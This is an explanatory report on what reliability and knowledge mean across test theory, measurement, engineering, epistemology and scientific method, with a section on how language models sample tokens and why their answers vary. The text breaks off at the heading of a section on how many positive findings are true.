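# Reliability and knowledge in science, engineering and AI language models

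## What reliability, knowledge and a language model's answer are

A source, an instrument or a machine is reliable if people can depend on it. Philosophers have long linked reliability to knowledge, and many hold that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it was formed reliably. Scientists and engineers act on a similar idea when they repeat measurements, test parts until they break and ask other people to check the results.

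Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicate the link between reliability and knowledge. They pass licensing exams in law and medicine but fail at some basic tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes this pattern of ability as "jagged". Such a model clearly holds many facts in some form. Whether it is reliable depends on what "reliable" means, and specialists use the word in at least three ways.

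### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who design examinations use the word for consistency. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, defines the reliability of test scores as the extent to which they agree across different occasions, different editions of the test and different raters. The usual model behind this treats an observed score X as a true score T plus an error E. The reliability coefficient is then the share of the variation in scores that comes from variation in true scores:

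reliability coefficient = Var(T) / Var(X)

"True score" is a slightly misleading name. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that it means the average score a person would get over repetitions of the test, which need not be a correct measure of anything. The tester also has to decide what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris imagine an investigator who wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank with new questions on a different day, but who calculates a reliability coefficient from a single sitting. The coefficient will probably be too high because it leaves out variation between days. A plainer word for what testers call reliability is repeatability, which means getting the same result when someone measures or asks again, whether or not the result is right.

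A ruler shows why the last clause matters. Suppose somebody sawed the first centimetre off a school ruler, and you measure a 15-centimetre pencil from the sawn end. The reading is 16 centimetres, and it will be the same tomorrow or if someone else measures the pencil. The average of a hundred readings is also 16, so repeating the measurement does not remove the error.

ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) distinguishes trueness, which is about getting the true result, from precision, which is about getting the same result again. JCGM's *measurement trueness*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology (the study of measurement), defines trueness as the closeness of the average of infinitely many readings to a reference value. Trueness depends on systematic error, which pushes every reading the same way, and not on random error. The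 sawn-off ruler has excellent precision but poor trueness.

Bias can likewise make a test less valid (worse at measuring what it is supposed to measure) without lowering its reliability in the tester's sense, as Lee and Harris point out. It can even raise the reliability coefficient. Suppose the wording of an arithmetic test makes weak readers lose a few marks every time they sit it. The loss is part of their average score, so it is included in Var(T), and the test looks more reliable than it would without the flaw.

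Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, apply "reliable" to the ways people form beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the account that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On that account, a process such as seeing or remembering is reliable if it has a high truth-ratio, meaning that a large share of the beliefs it produces are true. Wishful thinking and guesswork have low truth-ratios. Goldman leaves the threshold vague, but it should be well above one half and need not be 1. One can count how often the process has in fact been right, or how often it would tend to be right, including in situations that never came up. If someone has guessed only three times in her life and been right each time, her guessing is reliable by the first measure but not by the second.

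A truth-ratio is meaningful only over a stated range of uses. The sawn-off ruler gives a false length for every pencil, but it correctly shows which of two pencils is longer if the same person measures both. When a question has a single right answer, a high truth-ratio on that question also brings high repeatability, because right answers agree with one another. High repeatability doesn't guarantee a high truth-ratio, since the ruler's lengths are consistent but false.

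In engineering, reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), part of the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives this standard definition. The time can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance travelled, and the conditions include stress, environment and maintenance. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability* as a measure, expresses this ability as a probability, which engineers write R(t) for the interval from 0 to t.

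*Reliability is a new science* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the probabilistic definition to a 1957 report by an advisory group of the US Department of Defense. Airborne electronics in the Second World War had passed strict quality control and still failed at widely different times, so good condition on delivery was evidently not enough. The engineer's definition concerns whether a thing does a given job, and truth plays no part in it. The sawn-off ruler may serve for decades as a straight edge for drawing lines, but it fails on the first day if the job is measuring from its end.

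Even specialists mix these meanings. Li and colleagues report the 1957 definition but then define reliability as the repeatability of a system's performance across time and space, which brings the engineer's meaning somewhat closer to the tester's.

### Knowing that, knowing how, and judgement

"Knowledge" also has more than one meaning. Knowing that something is so means knowing a fact, as when a nurse knows that 4 grams a day is the usual upper limit of paracetamol for a healthy adult. Knowing how is a skill, such as giving an injection, that people often can't put into words. Judgement is deciding how general knowledge applies to a particular case, including whether one's own answer is good enough to act on. The nurse needs judgement to decide whether the usual limit is safe for a patient who weighs 40 kilograms and has a damaged liver.

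People disagree about how much of this a language model has. Knowing how the model works makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on text in small pieces. A program called a tokenizer cuts the question into tokens, each of them a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers and combines them, layer by layer, so that the numbers at the last position carry information from all the earlier ones. From these it calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

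p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. The text so far is "refund order please", and the vocabulary has only four tokens, each standing for something that a customer-service program could do next. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities, rounded here to whole percentages, depend on the temperature:

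| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

The program can then always choose the top candidate, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means choosing a token at random with each token's chance proportional to its probability. With sampling at temperature 1, the program would choose a token other than the top candidate in about 36 runs out of 100.

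The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because each choice becomes part of the input to the next, an early difference can affect everything that follows. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of only 20 tokens.

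These are probabilities about text. The 64 per cent in the table is the probability that the model gives, at temperature 1, to "look up the order" as the next token, not the probability that looking up the order is the right thing to do. The basic loop produces true and false sentences by the same steps, without checking them against the world. Researchers call a false sentence a hallucination when the model presents it as fact.

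### What training and tools add

The scores depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model mostly practises predicting the next token of existing text, and an algorithm changes the weights when the prediction is off. Nobody enters the facts directly, so if the paracetamol limit is in the weights, that is because it helped to predict text that mentions it. A stored fact is one that some question or measurement can draw out of the parameters, even if the model does not usually state it.

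To prepare the model for use, developers may train it further on chosen examples from one field. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. Preference is an imperfect guide to truth, since a reader who cannot check a dose may well prefer the answer that sounds more certain. For mathematics and computer code, developers have a stricter method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases the reward on a check that the answer is correct. Some models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

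People generally use a language model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and access to the web. Developers call a system an agent when it runs a model in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as writing text. With tools, a model can use facts that are not in its weights. For example, it can search a drug reference and copy the limit into its answer. It still writes both the search query and the answer token by token, and can make mistakes in either.

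### Why the same question gets different answers

Sampling is the most obvious cause of variation in a model's output. An operator can control it, because a computer generates its "random" numbers with an algorithm that starts from a value called the seed. If the seed, model, input and numerical conditions are the same, the draws and the text will be too. The operator can also set the temperature to zero, which in most software means greedy decoding, with no random draw.

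In practice the text can still vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 can come to 0.6 or to 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair is added first. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the shape of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This changes only the last digits, but when two candidates are nearly tied, that can be enough to swap first and second place. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in nearly all such services mainly to changing server load, which changes the batch size. So the wording of an answer about medicines, and occasionally its content, may depend on how many other people are using the service at the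 time.

Often the input is not the same either, even if it looks the same to the user. The system may have added different stored notes or search results to the question, or a web page may have changed. All these differences have larger effects in agents. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a support agent gets the same customer message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it checks the account, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a human.

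An operator who runs a model on their own machines can remove much of this variation. The model may still give the same wrong answer every time, like the sawn-off ruler, though its errors may not look regular to users. IEEE's *Reliability* explains that ordinary software has deterministic failures that seem random because they depend on the particular input. A model with sampling switched off can behave the same way. If one phrasing of a question always triggers the error and another never does, a user who doesn't know the trigger will think the model is erratic.

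### Three forms of the question

Whether reliability and knowledge can come apart is a question with three forms:

- Can a system hold facts without being reliable?
- Can a system be reliable without storing the facts?
- Can anyone measure reliability apart from accuracy, the share of questions that a system gets right on average?

Suppose that someone asks a model for the most paracetamol a healthy adult can take in 24 hours. The usual answer is 4 grams.

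One model might store the figure in its weights and give it whenever the question comes in those words. But the same model might write 6 grams one time in ten when the question uses a brand name or comes in the middle of a long plan for a patient's medicines. Its truth-ratio over all the ways people ask would then be too low for use on a hospital ward.

A different model might have no usable dose figures in its weights, look up every dose in a current drug reference, and decline to answer when the lookup fails. Nearly everything it states about doses would be true. A sceptic could object that the doses are still stored, in the reference book, and that we should assess the model and the book together. The model also needs some facts of its own to find the right page, such as that Panadol is paracetamol. Experiments would be needed to find out how many such facts it can do without.

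Suppose the paracetamol question is one of 100 dose questions in a test, and two more models, A and B, each get 90 right. Model A misses the same ten drugs on every run, while model B misses a random ten each time. Asking A twice will never expose a mistake, but a pharmacist who has found the ten drugs can avoid using A for them. Asking B twice will expose about nine in ten of its mistakes, but there is no fixed list of drugs to avoid. This difference would disappear at 100 per cent accuracy, because neither model would make mistakes, so accuracy and consistency cannot be wholly independent measurements. At 90 per cent the difference matters a good deal. If paracetamol is one of A's ten drugs, A gives the wrong limit to everyone who asks, while B gives it to one person in ten.

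## Why a true belief needs a reliable source to count as knowledge

To ask whether reliability and knowledge can come apart is to assume that they usually go together. The philosophical case for linking them starts from lucky guesses. Suppose a student nurse has never learned the daily limit for paracetamol. She picks the number of her house, and so comes to believe that the limit is 4 grams. She is right, but hardly anyone would say that she knows the limit. Until the 1960s most philosophers would have said that she lacks justification, meaning good grounds for her belief. On their definition, a person S knows a proposition p if three things hold:

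1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. S is justified in believing p.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) showed that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. He assumed that people can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if you justifiably believe one thing and correctly deduce another from it, you are justified in believing the second too.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and justified, but he bases it on the coins in Jones's pocket. In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns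 a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Smith's conclusion is true because Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Requiring that knowledge never rest on a falsehood would rule out both of Smith's cases, because he reasons from a false belief each time, but it would not rule out an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry is driving through the country, sees a barn and believes that it is a barn. He is right, but the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look just like barns from the road, and he would have mistaken any of them for a barn. Henry does not rely on a false premise, since he simply looks, but many people still deny that he knows he is seeing a barn.

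The nurse, Smith and Henry are all right by accident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Unger proposed in 1968 that a person knows something if and only if it is not at all accidental that the person is right about it. That sounds correct but doesn't explain what makes a true belief non-accidental. Reliabilists answer that it is how the belief was formed.

### Ramsey, Armstrong and Goldman

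The idea is older than Gettier's cases. In *Knowledge*, a short note from 1929, Frank Ramsey counted a belief as knowledge if it is true, the person is certain of it and a reliable process produced it. The note contains little argument, but Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, finds more in Ramsey's 1926 paper on probability. There Ramsey held that the mind works by general habits and that we should judge these habits by their results. In one of his examples, a person sees that a toadstool is yellow and concludes that it is unwholesome. The best degree of confidence for this person is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Tang stresses that Ramsey meant the actual proportion, even if the person has no idea what it is.

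David Armstrong compared a knower with a thermometer in 1973. A working thermometer reads 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees, and given the laws of nature it would not read 20 otherwise. A thermometer stuck at 20 is also right whenever the room happens to be at 20, but only in the way that the student nurse is right about paracetamol. Armstrong applied the comparison to beliefs that people do not reach by reasoning, such as believing it is raining when they can see the rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted such a belief as knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth by the laws of nature. His chapter *Non-Inferential Knowledge (2)* (online edition, 2009) starts its defence of this analysis from the claim that some law-like connection between the belief and the thing believed is at least necessary.

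A guarantee is a lot to ask of human eyesight. Goldman's theory, known as process reliabilism, needs only a high truth-ratio. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, kept justification as a condition of knowledge but explained it through the causes of the belief. He argued that earlier theories had failed because they ignored why a person holds a belief. Take Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of thoroughly muddled reasoning. What he believes could not possibly be false, but he isn't justified in believing it. Goldman also wanted to avoid defining justification with words such as "evidence" or "reasonable", which already contain a verdict on the belief. Slightly simplified, his conditions are these:

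- If a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, such as seeing, directly produces S's belief in p, then S's belief is justified.
- If a process that works on other beliefs, such as reasoning, directly produces S's belief in p, then S's belief is justified provided that those other beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable.
- No other beliefs are justified.

A process is conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. Goldman needed this weaker notion because good reasoning can't be expected to yield truths from false premises, and memory can't turn a false belief into a true one. Together, the conditions require a justified belief to have an unbroken history of good processes, but the believer doesn't have to remember that history. Someone who read compelling evidence years ago and now remembers only the conclusion may still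 be justified in believing it, even if they can't say why.

Goldman then found a counterexample to his conditions. A man's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia and later developed fake memories of being seven. He keeps believing the memories. They are genuine, so the process is reliable, but Goldman agreed that the man is not justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must not have available another reliable or conditionally reliable process that, if also used, would have led them to drop the belief. He had in mind recalling evidence and working out what it implies, rather than gathering more evidence, because a duty to gather more would never end. He admitted that "available" is vague.

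Goldman also admitted in a footnote that his conditions for justified belief allow errors to accumulate. Suppose a belief results from ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The belief still counts as justified if 90 per cent is reliable enough for each step. Goldman said he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a theorist with stricter aims could strengthen the conditions.

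This does not yet solve Gettier's problem. Smith listened to a well-placed speaker, counted coins and made a valid deduction, all of which usually lead to true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest reliabilist account, which defines knowledge as true belief from a reliable process, so Smith would seem to know. Goldman allowed for this by leaving room for a further condition on knowledge.

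### Sensitivity, epistemic safety and the lottery ticket

The further condition usually concerns what would have happened if things had been slightly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes global reliability, a process's record over all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which is about getting the truth in situations linked to the one at hand. Henry's eyesight is globally reliable, but in the district with the façades it is not locally reliable for telling barns from other things.

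Robert Nozick proposed a condition of this local kind in 1981, now called sensitivity, which requires that S would not have believed p if p had been false. He added that S should still believe p if p remained true in slightly different circumstances, and he held S's method fixed throughout. Gettier's Smith fails the sensitivity test because he would still have believed that the successful man had ten coins if he himself had been carrying nine. Henry also fails if a façade would have stood in the barn's place.

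But requiring sensitivity seems to rule out too much. Ernest Sosa gave the example of someone who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. This person surely knows where the bag is going, but would have believed the same thing if the bag had somehow caught on the way down. Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with what this report calls epistemic safety. In his version, if S were to believe p, p would be true. Duncan Pritchard, who developed the idea at length, explained it in terms of luck. On his account, a belief is epistemically safe if, formed that way, it could not easily have been false. Sensitivity depends on the nearest situation in which p is false, however far-fetched, whereas epistemic safety depends only on situations close to the actual one. If bags almost never catch in the chute, and nothing was about to make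 this one catch, the belief about the rubbish is epistemically safe.

A true belief may fall short of knowledge even when the method behind it is almost always right. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets, and the draw has taken place but you haven't heard the result. You conclude from the odds alone that your ticket has lost, and it has. People who reason this way are right 99.9999 per cent of the time. Yet most philosophers deny that you know you have lost, and it fits their view that people keep their tickets until they have seen the numbers. The belief is not sensitive, because you would have held it even if you had won. Pritchard argues that it is not epistemically safe either, meaning that it could easily have been false, since only a few balls would have had to fall differently for your ticket to win.

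Suppose you read the winning lottery numbers in a newspaper, and misprints make readers wrong about their tickets once in 10,000 times. That is a hundred times the error rate of reasoning from the odds, but reading the result is an ordinary way of coming to know it. If a misprint could get into the paper only after several people had missed it, then it could not easily have happened, and the belief is epistemically safe despite its lower truth-ratio.

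This explanation works only if closeness means similarity to the actual situation rather than probability. If "could not easily have been false" meant "is false in very few of the close situations", the lottery belief would meet the condition. Pritchard therefore tolerates almost no error in the closest situations. A critic can fairly ask why a printing error is a larger departure from reality than a ball bouncing differently, and nobody has an agreed way to measure this. The lottery supports the claim that a high truth-ratio is not enough for knowledge more strongly than it supports the claim that epistemic safety is what else knowledge requires.

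The simple definition has the opposite problem with Nelson's mathematical belief. It counts the belief as epistemically safe, however bad his reasoning, because a mathematical truth could not have been false in any situation. Defenders reply that we should ask whether the same method could easily have led him to a false belief about a similar proposition. This seems right, but it means considering the method's record again, which is close to Goldman's original idea.

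### The clairvoyant and the deceived thinker

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that a person can form beliefs by a reliable process without having any reason to trust it. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. He has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, with no accompanying image or feeling. BonJour thinks Norman's belief is not justified, even though his power is reliable.

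Goldman's extra condition handles BonJour's related example of Samantha, who trusts her own clairvoyance and ignores strong evidence that the President is somewhere else, because she could have used that evidence. Norman has no such evidence. Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman's belief has some initial justification, which something else then defeats. For example, one might say that Norman ought to wonder why he has never noticed such a power before.

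In 1992 Goldman instead proposed that people keep mental lists of processes they regard as reliable or unreliable, and judge new cases by their resemblance to the items on the lists. Clairvoyance resembles processes on most people's unreliable list, so they judge Norman unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This may well explain the intuition, but it doesn't establish whether the intuition is correct. Jack Lyons offers a more substantial reply, which is that a belief formed without conscious reasoning is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and inborn constraints, as eyesight did. Readers tend to imagine that Norman's power appeared suddenly, perhaps after brain surgery, and a power like that would fail the test. If Lyons is right, Norman is no longer a counterexample, but reliability alone is not sufficient for justification.

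In *Abstract for Internalism and Irrationality*, Wallis questions the example itself. He argues that BonJour wrongly assumes we can easily separate a person's psychological processes from how things look to that person.

In the 1980s, Stewart Cohen and others described a reverse case, in which an evil demon feeds people experiences exactly like ours, all of them illusions. These people reason as carefully as we do, but their perception is so unreliable that nearly everything they believe about their surroundings is false. Still, it seems harsh to call their beliefs unjustified when they have the same experiences as we do. Some reliabilists answer that we should rate perception by how well it works in our world, or in the conditions that are normal for it. Others accept that the victims are unjustified but give them another kind of credit. Pritchard calls such beliefs blameless, and Lyons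 points out that the victims' reasoning is still conditionally reliable.

The second group of replies seems good enough if the subject is knowledge. The victims' beliefs about their surroundings are false, so neither side claims that they know what is around them. The example therefore challenges the claim that justification needs reliability, but not the claim that knowledge does.

### Producing a belief and checking it

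Philosophers disagree about Norman and the demon's victims because they have different requirements for justification. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer. The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes BonJour's remark that having a reason is "an essentially internalist notion". Evidentialists, who are often internalists too, hold that a belief is justified if it fits the person's evidence. Both require reasons that the believer could in principle give. Reliabilists require the belief to come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give any reason for it.

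Goldman considered adding the internalist's demand to his own, so that a believer would also need a reliably formed belief that the first belief was reliably formed. He rejected this because young children and animals have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from, and he thought they obviously have justified beliefs. Reliable production and checking are separate demands, and a belief can meet either one alone. A toddler who sees a dog in the garden forms a belief reliably but can't give reasons for it. The demon's victims can give the same reasons as we do for everything they believe, but their beliefs aren't reliably formed.

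A person can also have reasons for a belief without having checked it well. Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. If the gauge is reliable, so is each step in her reasoning, and her conclusion appears to meet the standard of simple reliabilism. One diagnosis, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that her investigation could never have counted against the gauge, even if the gauge were broken. Dipping a stick into the tank could have revealed a fault.

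Vogel's example is a problem not only for reliabilists but for anyone who thinks that people can justifiably use a source before they have established that it is reliable. Forbidding this would be worse, because people would then need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on, and they could never begin.

### Which process, and over which cases?

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) raise what is probably the most discussed objection to Goldman's theory. A woman looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The chain of events from the tree to her belief happens only once, so it has no interesting proportion of true beliefs. We have to rate the reliability of a type of process it belongs to, and it belongs to indefinitely many types. She is using her eyes. She is also judging a tree by the shape of its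 leaves, which is probably more reliable than eyesight in general. And she is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually fails, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass.

Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must follow a principle instead of picking whichever type gives the desired answer in each case. Its verdicts must be believable. It must also remain a reliabilist theory, which rules out defining the relevant type as "belief based on adequate evidence".

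Everyday types are too broad to meet these requirements. A hasty glance is enough to tell you that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has. The narrowest types also fail. Suppose two people both identify an elm from the notches along the edge of a leaf. One knows what elms look like, while the other counts the notches, divides by six, gets nine, and believes for no reason that nine is the magic number for elms. If we group together only beliefs with exactly the same causes, each person's type contains only true beliefs, because nothing but an elm produces that appearance. The superstitious belief is then rated as reliable as the other, although a reliabilist should want to tell them apart. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

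Reliabilists have continued to propose ways of identifying the relevant type of process. In 2019, Lyons identified it with all the mental procedures behind a belief, together with conditions that affect how they run, such as lighting and attention. Erik Olsson instead drew on ordinary language. In experiments from the 1970s, nearly everyone naming an object chose the same middle level of description, "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador", and Olsson suggested that people describe ways of forming beliefs in much the same way. Martin Jönsson later found that viewers of short film clips tended to agree on how the characters had reached their conclusions, and that viewers' ratings of reliability correlated with their judgements about justification. This is evidence that people share a way of sorting processes, though it could be a bad way.

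Juan Comesaña replies that the critics have the same problem. Evidentialists need to say when a person bases a belief on some evidence rather than merely having the evidence, and to do that they must pick out a process too. Goldman points out that the problem also arises outside philosophy. If you watch a friend sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots, you can reasonably conclude that she has a reliable technique, even if you can't describe it.

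Goldman's example is persuasive, but your conclusion is about shots like the ones you saw and may not hold outdoors in a wind. Conee and Feldman take from William Alston the suggestion that a process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths over a wide range of situations of the kind we typically meet. We also have to decide which situations are typical and which period to consider. Matthew Frise notes that weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so the proportion of true beliefs we get from believing them depends on the period. The generality problem is still an open objection to a complete theory of justification, but in practice people can work around it by stating which process they are rating and over which cases.

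### What reliability adds to a true belief

The last objection concerns the value of knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates remarks that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there just as well as a guide who knows the road, so it isn't obvious why anyone should prefer knowledge. Linda Zagzebski used a comparison with espresso to argue that this problem is worse for reliabilists. If two cups taste equally good, one isn't better because it came from a reliable machine. Likewise, if we value reliable processes only because they lead to true beliefs, a true belief is no better for having come from one.

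Ramsey's argument for reliabilism leads to this conclusion. As Tang reconstructs it, Ramsey thought that beliefs are for guiding action, and that a belief does this well when it is true. We can therefore praise a single belief only for being true. When we call a belief reasonable, we are praising the habit that produced it, and we praise that habit because it tends to produce true beliefs.

Plato's own reply was that people tend to lose true opinions unless something secures them, whereas knowledge lasts. Goldman and Olsson replied in 2009 that someone who forms a true belief reliably can expect more true beliefs later than someone who forms it by luck. Suppose two travellers both form a true belief about which way to turn at a fork, one by using a map that is right 95 per cent of the time and the other by tossing a coin. If their chances at each of the next four forks are independent, the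 traveller with the map has about an 81 per cent chance of getting all four right, and the one with the coin about 6 per cent.

This advantage is real, but it depends on the traveller keeping the map and meeting more forks. Sosa looks for the extra value in the belief itself, and compares knowledge to an archer's hit that comes from skill rather than a lucky gust. A skilful hit deserves more credit than a lucky one, but it is less clear whether it is worth more to anyone.

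### Craig's good informant

A stranger choosing which traveller to follow would not know that both were right at the first fork, because only someone who already knew the road could tell. In his 1990 book *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Edward Craig explained the concept of knowledge from this stranger's position. He asked what people need the concept for, rather than looking for a definition that survives every counterexample.

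People need true beliefs about their surroundings, and other people are often better placed to have them. Someone who wants to find out whether the river has flooded therefore looks for a good informant, who must be within reach, willing to talk and very likely to be right. The informant also needs a recognisable feature that goes with being right, such as having just come from the bridge, because the inquirer doesn't yet have the answer and so can't choose informants by whether what they say is true. On Craig's account, people developed the concept of knowledge to mark out good informants.

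People want to recommend informants to others, who may have different needs, have more at stake or ask in slightly different circumstances. They therefore benefit from a concept that doesn't depend on any one person's situation. Craig calls the shift to such a concept objectivisation. It raises the standard of reliability and loosens the requirement that the informant be willing or easy to recognise. For example, a miser can know where he buried his gold even if he won't tell anyone.

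Several of the earlier cases look less puzzling on this view. Nobody looking for barns would want to rely on Henry in a district full of barn façades. Someone who says your lottery ticket has lost, purely because of the odds, tells you nothing you couldn't have worked out yourself. Norman is very likely to be right, but others can't tell that he is, at least until somebody keeps a record of his pronouncements. The informant therefore has to form beliefs reliably, while the person who asks is mainly responsible for checking. On the question of value, an inquirer who can't yet tell which beliefs are true has good reason to care which people are reliable.

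Whether a hearer gains knowledge from testimony also depends on how the speaker formed the belief. Sanford Goldberg imagines a witness whose belief is true but was formed in a way that falls just short of the standard for justification. According to Goldberg, a hearer who accepts the testimony doesn't gain knowledge, even if the hearer did nothing wrong.

In Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, a schoolteacher who is a devout creationist doesn't believe the theory of evolution, but she thinks it her duty to teach it and does so accurately from good sources. Her pupils believe her and, in Lackey's view, come to know what she has taught them. She is an excellent informant about evolution, but on the usual definition of knowledge she doesn't know what she teaches, because she doesn't believe it. Craig could reply to this objection that he set out to explain why people have the concept of knowledge,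 and that informants normally do believe what they say. This is a fair defence of his history of the concept, but if Lackey is right about the teacher, people can gain knowledge from a reliable informant who lacks it.

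## How science makes its results reliable

When scientists ask a new question, they can't rely on anyone's record of answering it correctly, because nobody knows the answer yet. A team testing whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, for example, has to check its result in other ways. It starts by checking the instrument that measures blood pressure and, if all goes well, ends with a finding that other scientists accept.

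### Instruments and comparisons

The team first calibrates its blood-pressure monitors by comparing their readings with those of a more trusted device and correcting for the difference. This reveals a constant error, such as a monitor always reading 8 units too high, but not faults that develop later, for example if someone drops the monitor the next day.

An accurate instrument may still measure the wrong thing. Many people's blood pressure rises when they see a doctor, so a correct reading in the clinic can be a poor guide to their pressure at home. In *Why Trust Science?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2020) lists three parts of a good measure: a description of the concept, a formal way of representing it, such as a scale or an index, and a procedure for assigning values. Scientists also need an argument that the three fit together.

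Even then, the measure may not suit a particular use. Cartwright takes the example of the US consumer price index from Julian Reiss. The index may track average prices reasonably well, but the average includes prices at cheap suburban stores that veterans living on benefits often can't get to. If the government raises their benefits in line with the index, their standard of living may still fall.

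Next, the team has to rule out other causes. Suppose patients' blood pressure falls by 10 units after a month on the drug. People usually join such a trial because of a high reading, and a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one even without treatment. Some patients may also have cut down on salt. The team therefore assigns patients at random to the drug or to a dummy pill and compares the two groups. Other causes, including ones nobody has thought of, then differ between the groups only by chance.

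Events after random assignment can still bias the trial. If the drug makes some patients dizzy and they drop out, the groups are no longer comparable. The trial alone also can't show that the drug will work in people unlike those who took part.

### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

If the group on the drug does better, how good that evidence is depends on how easily the same result could have happened with a useless drug. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) calls a claim severely tested to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found its flaws if it had any. So it is not enough for the data to agree with the claim. This is close to Nozick's sensitivity condition, which requires that a person would not have believed something if it had been false. But Mayo applies the idea to test procedures and states it using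 probability, so scientists can often calculate how severe a test was.

For example, suppose the team chooses one outcome in advance and calls the result positive only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time, the usual threshold for "statistical significance". A useless drug then has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the team measures 20 unrelated outcomes and reports whichever looks best, the chance that a useless drug passes at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The published result could look the same in both cases, but in the second it is hardly evidence. We have to know how the result was produced to judge it, as with justified belief in Goldman's account.

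Mayo also separates whether a claim is well tested from whether it is probable. For example, a drug probably works if three closely related drugs do, even if its own trial was worthless.

Many researchers now preregister their studies by publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect the data. Readers can then see whether the researchers picked the best of 20 outcomes to report. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration does less to make tests severe than its supporters think. Researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as data that don't fit the assumptions of the planned analysis. But if a procedure allows departures, nobody knows how many there would be over a long run of repetitions, so nobody knows the procedure's true error rate. This is a fair objection to quoting an exact error rate, but a public plan still makes it much harder for researchers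 to hide that they switched outcomes.

A test can be severe for one claim and not for another. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000 and a trial gives the drug to 100 people, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them will have it. The trial might be a severe test of whether the drug lowers blood pressure but provide almost no evidence about whether it is free of rare side effects.

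### How many positive findings are true

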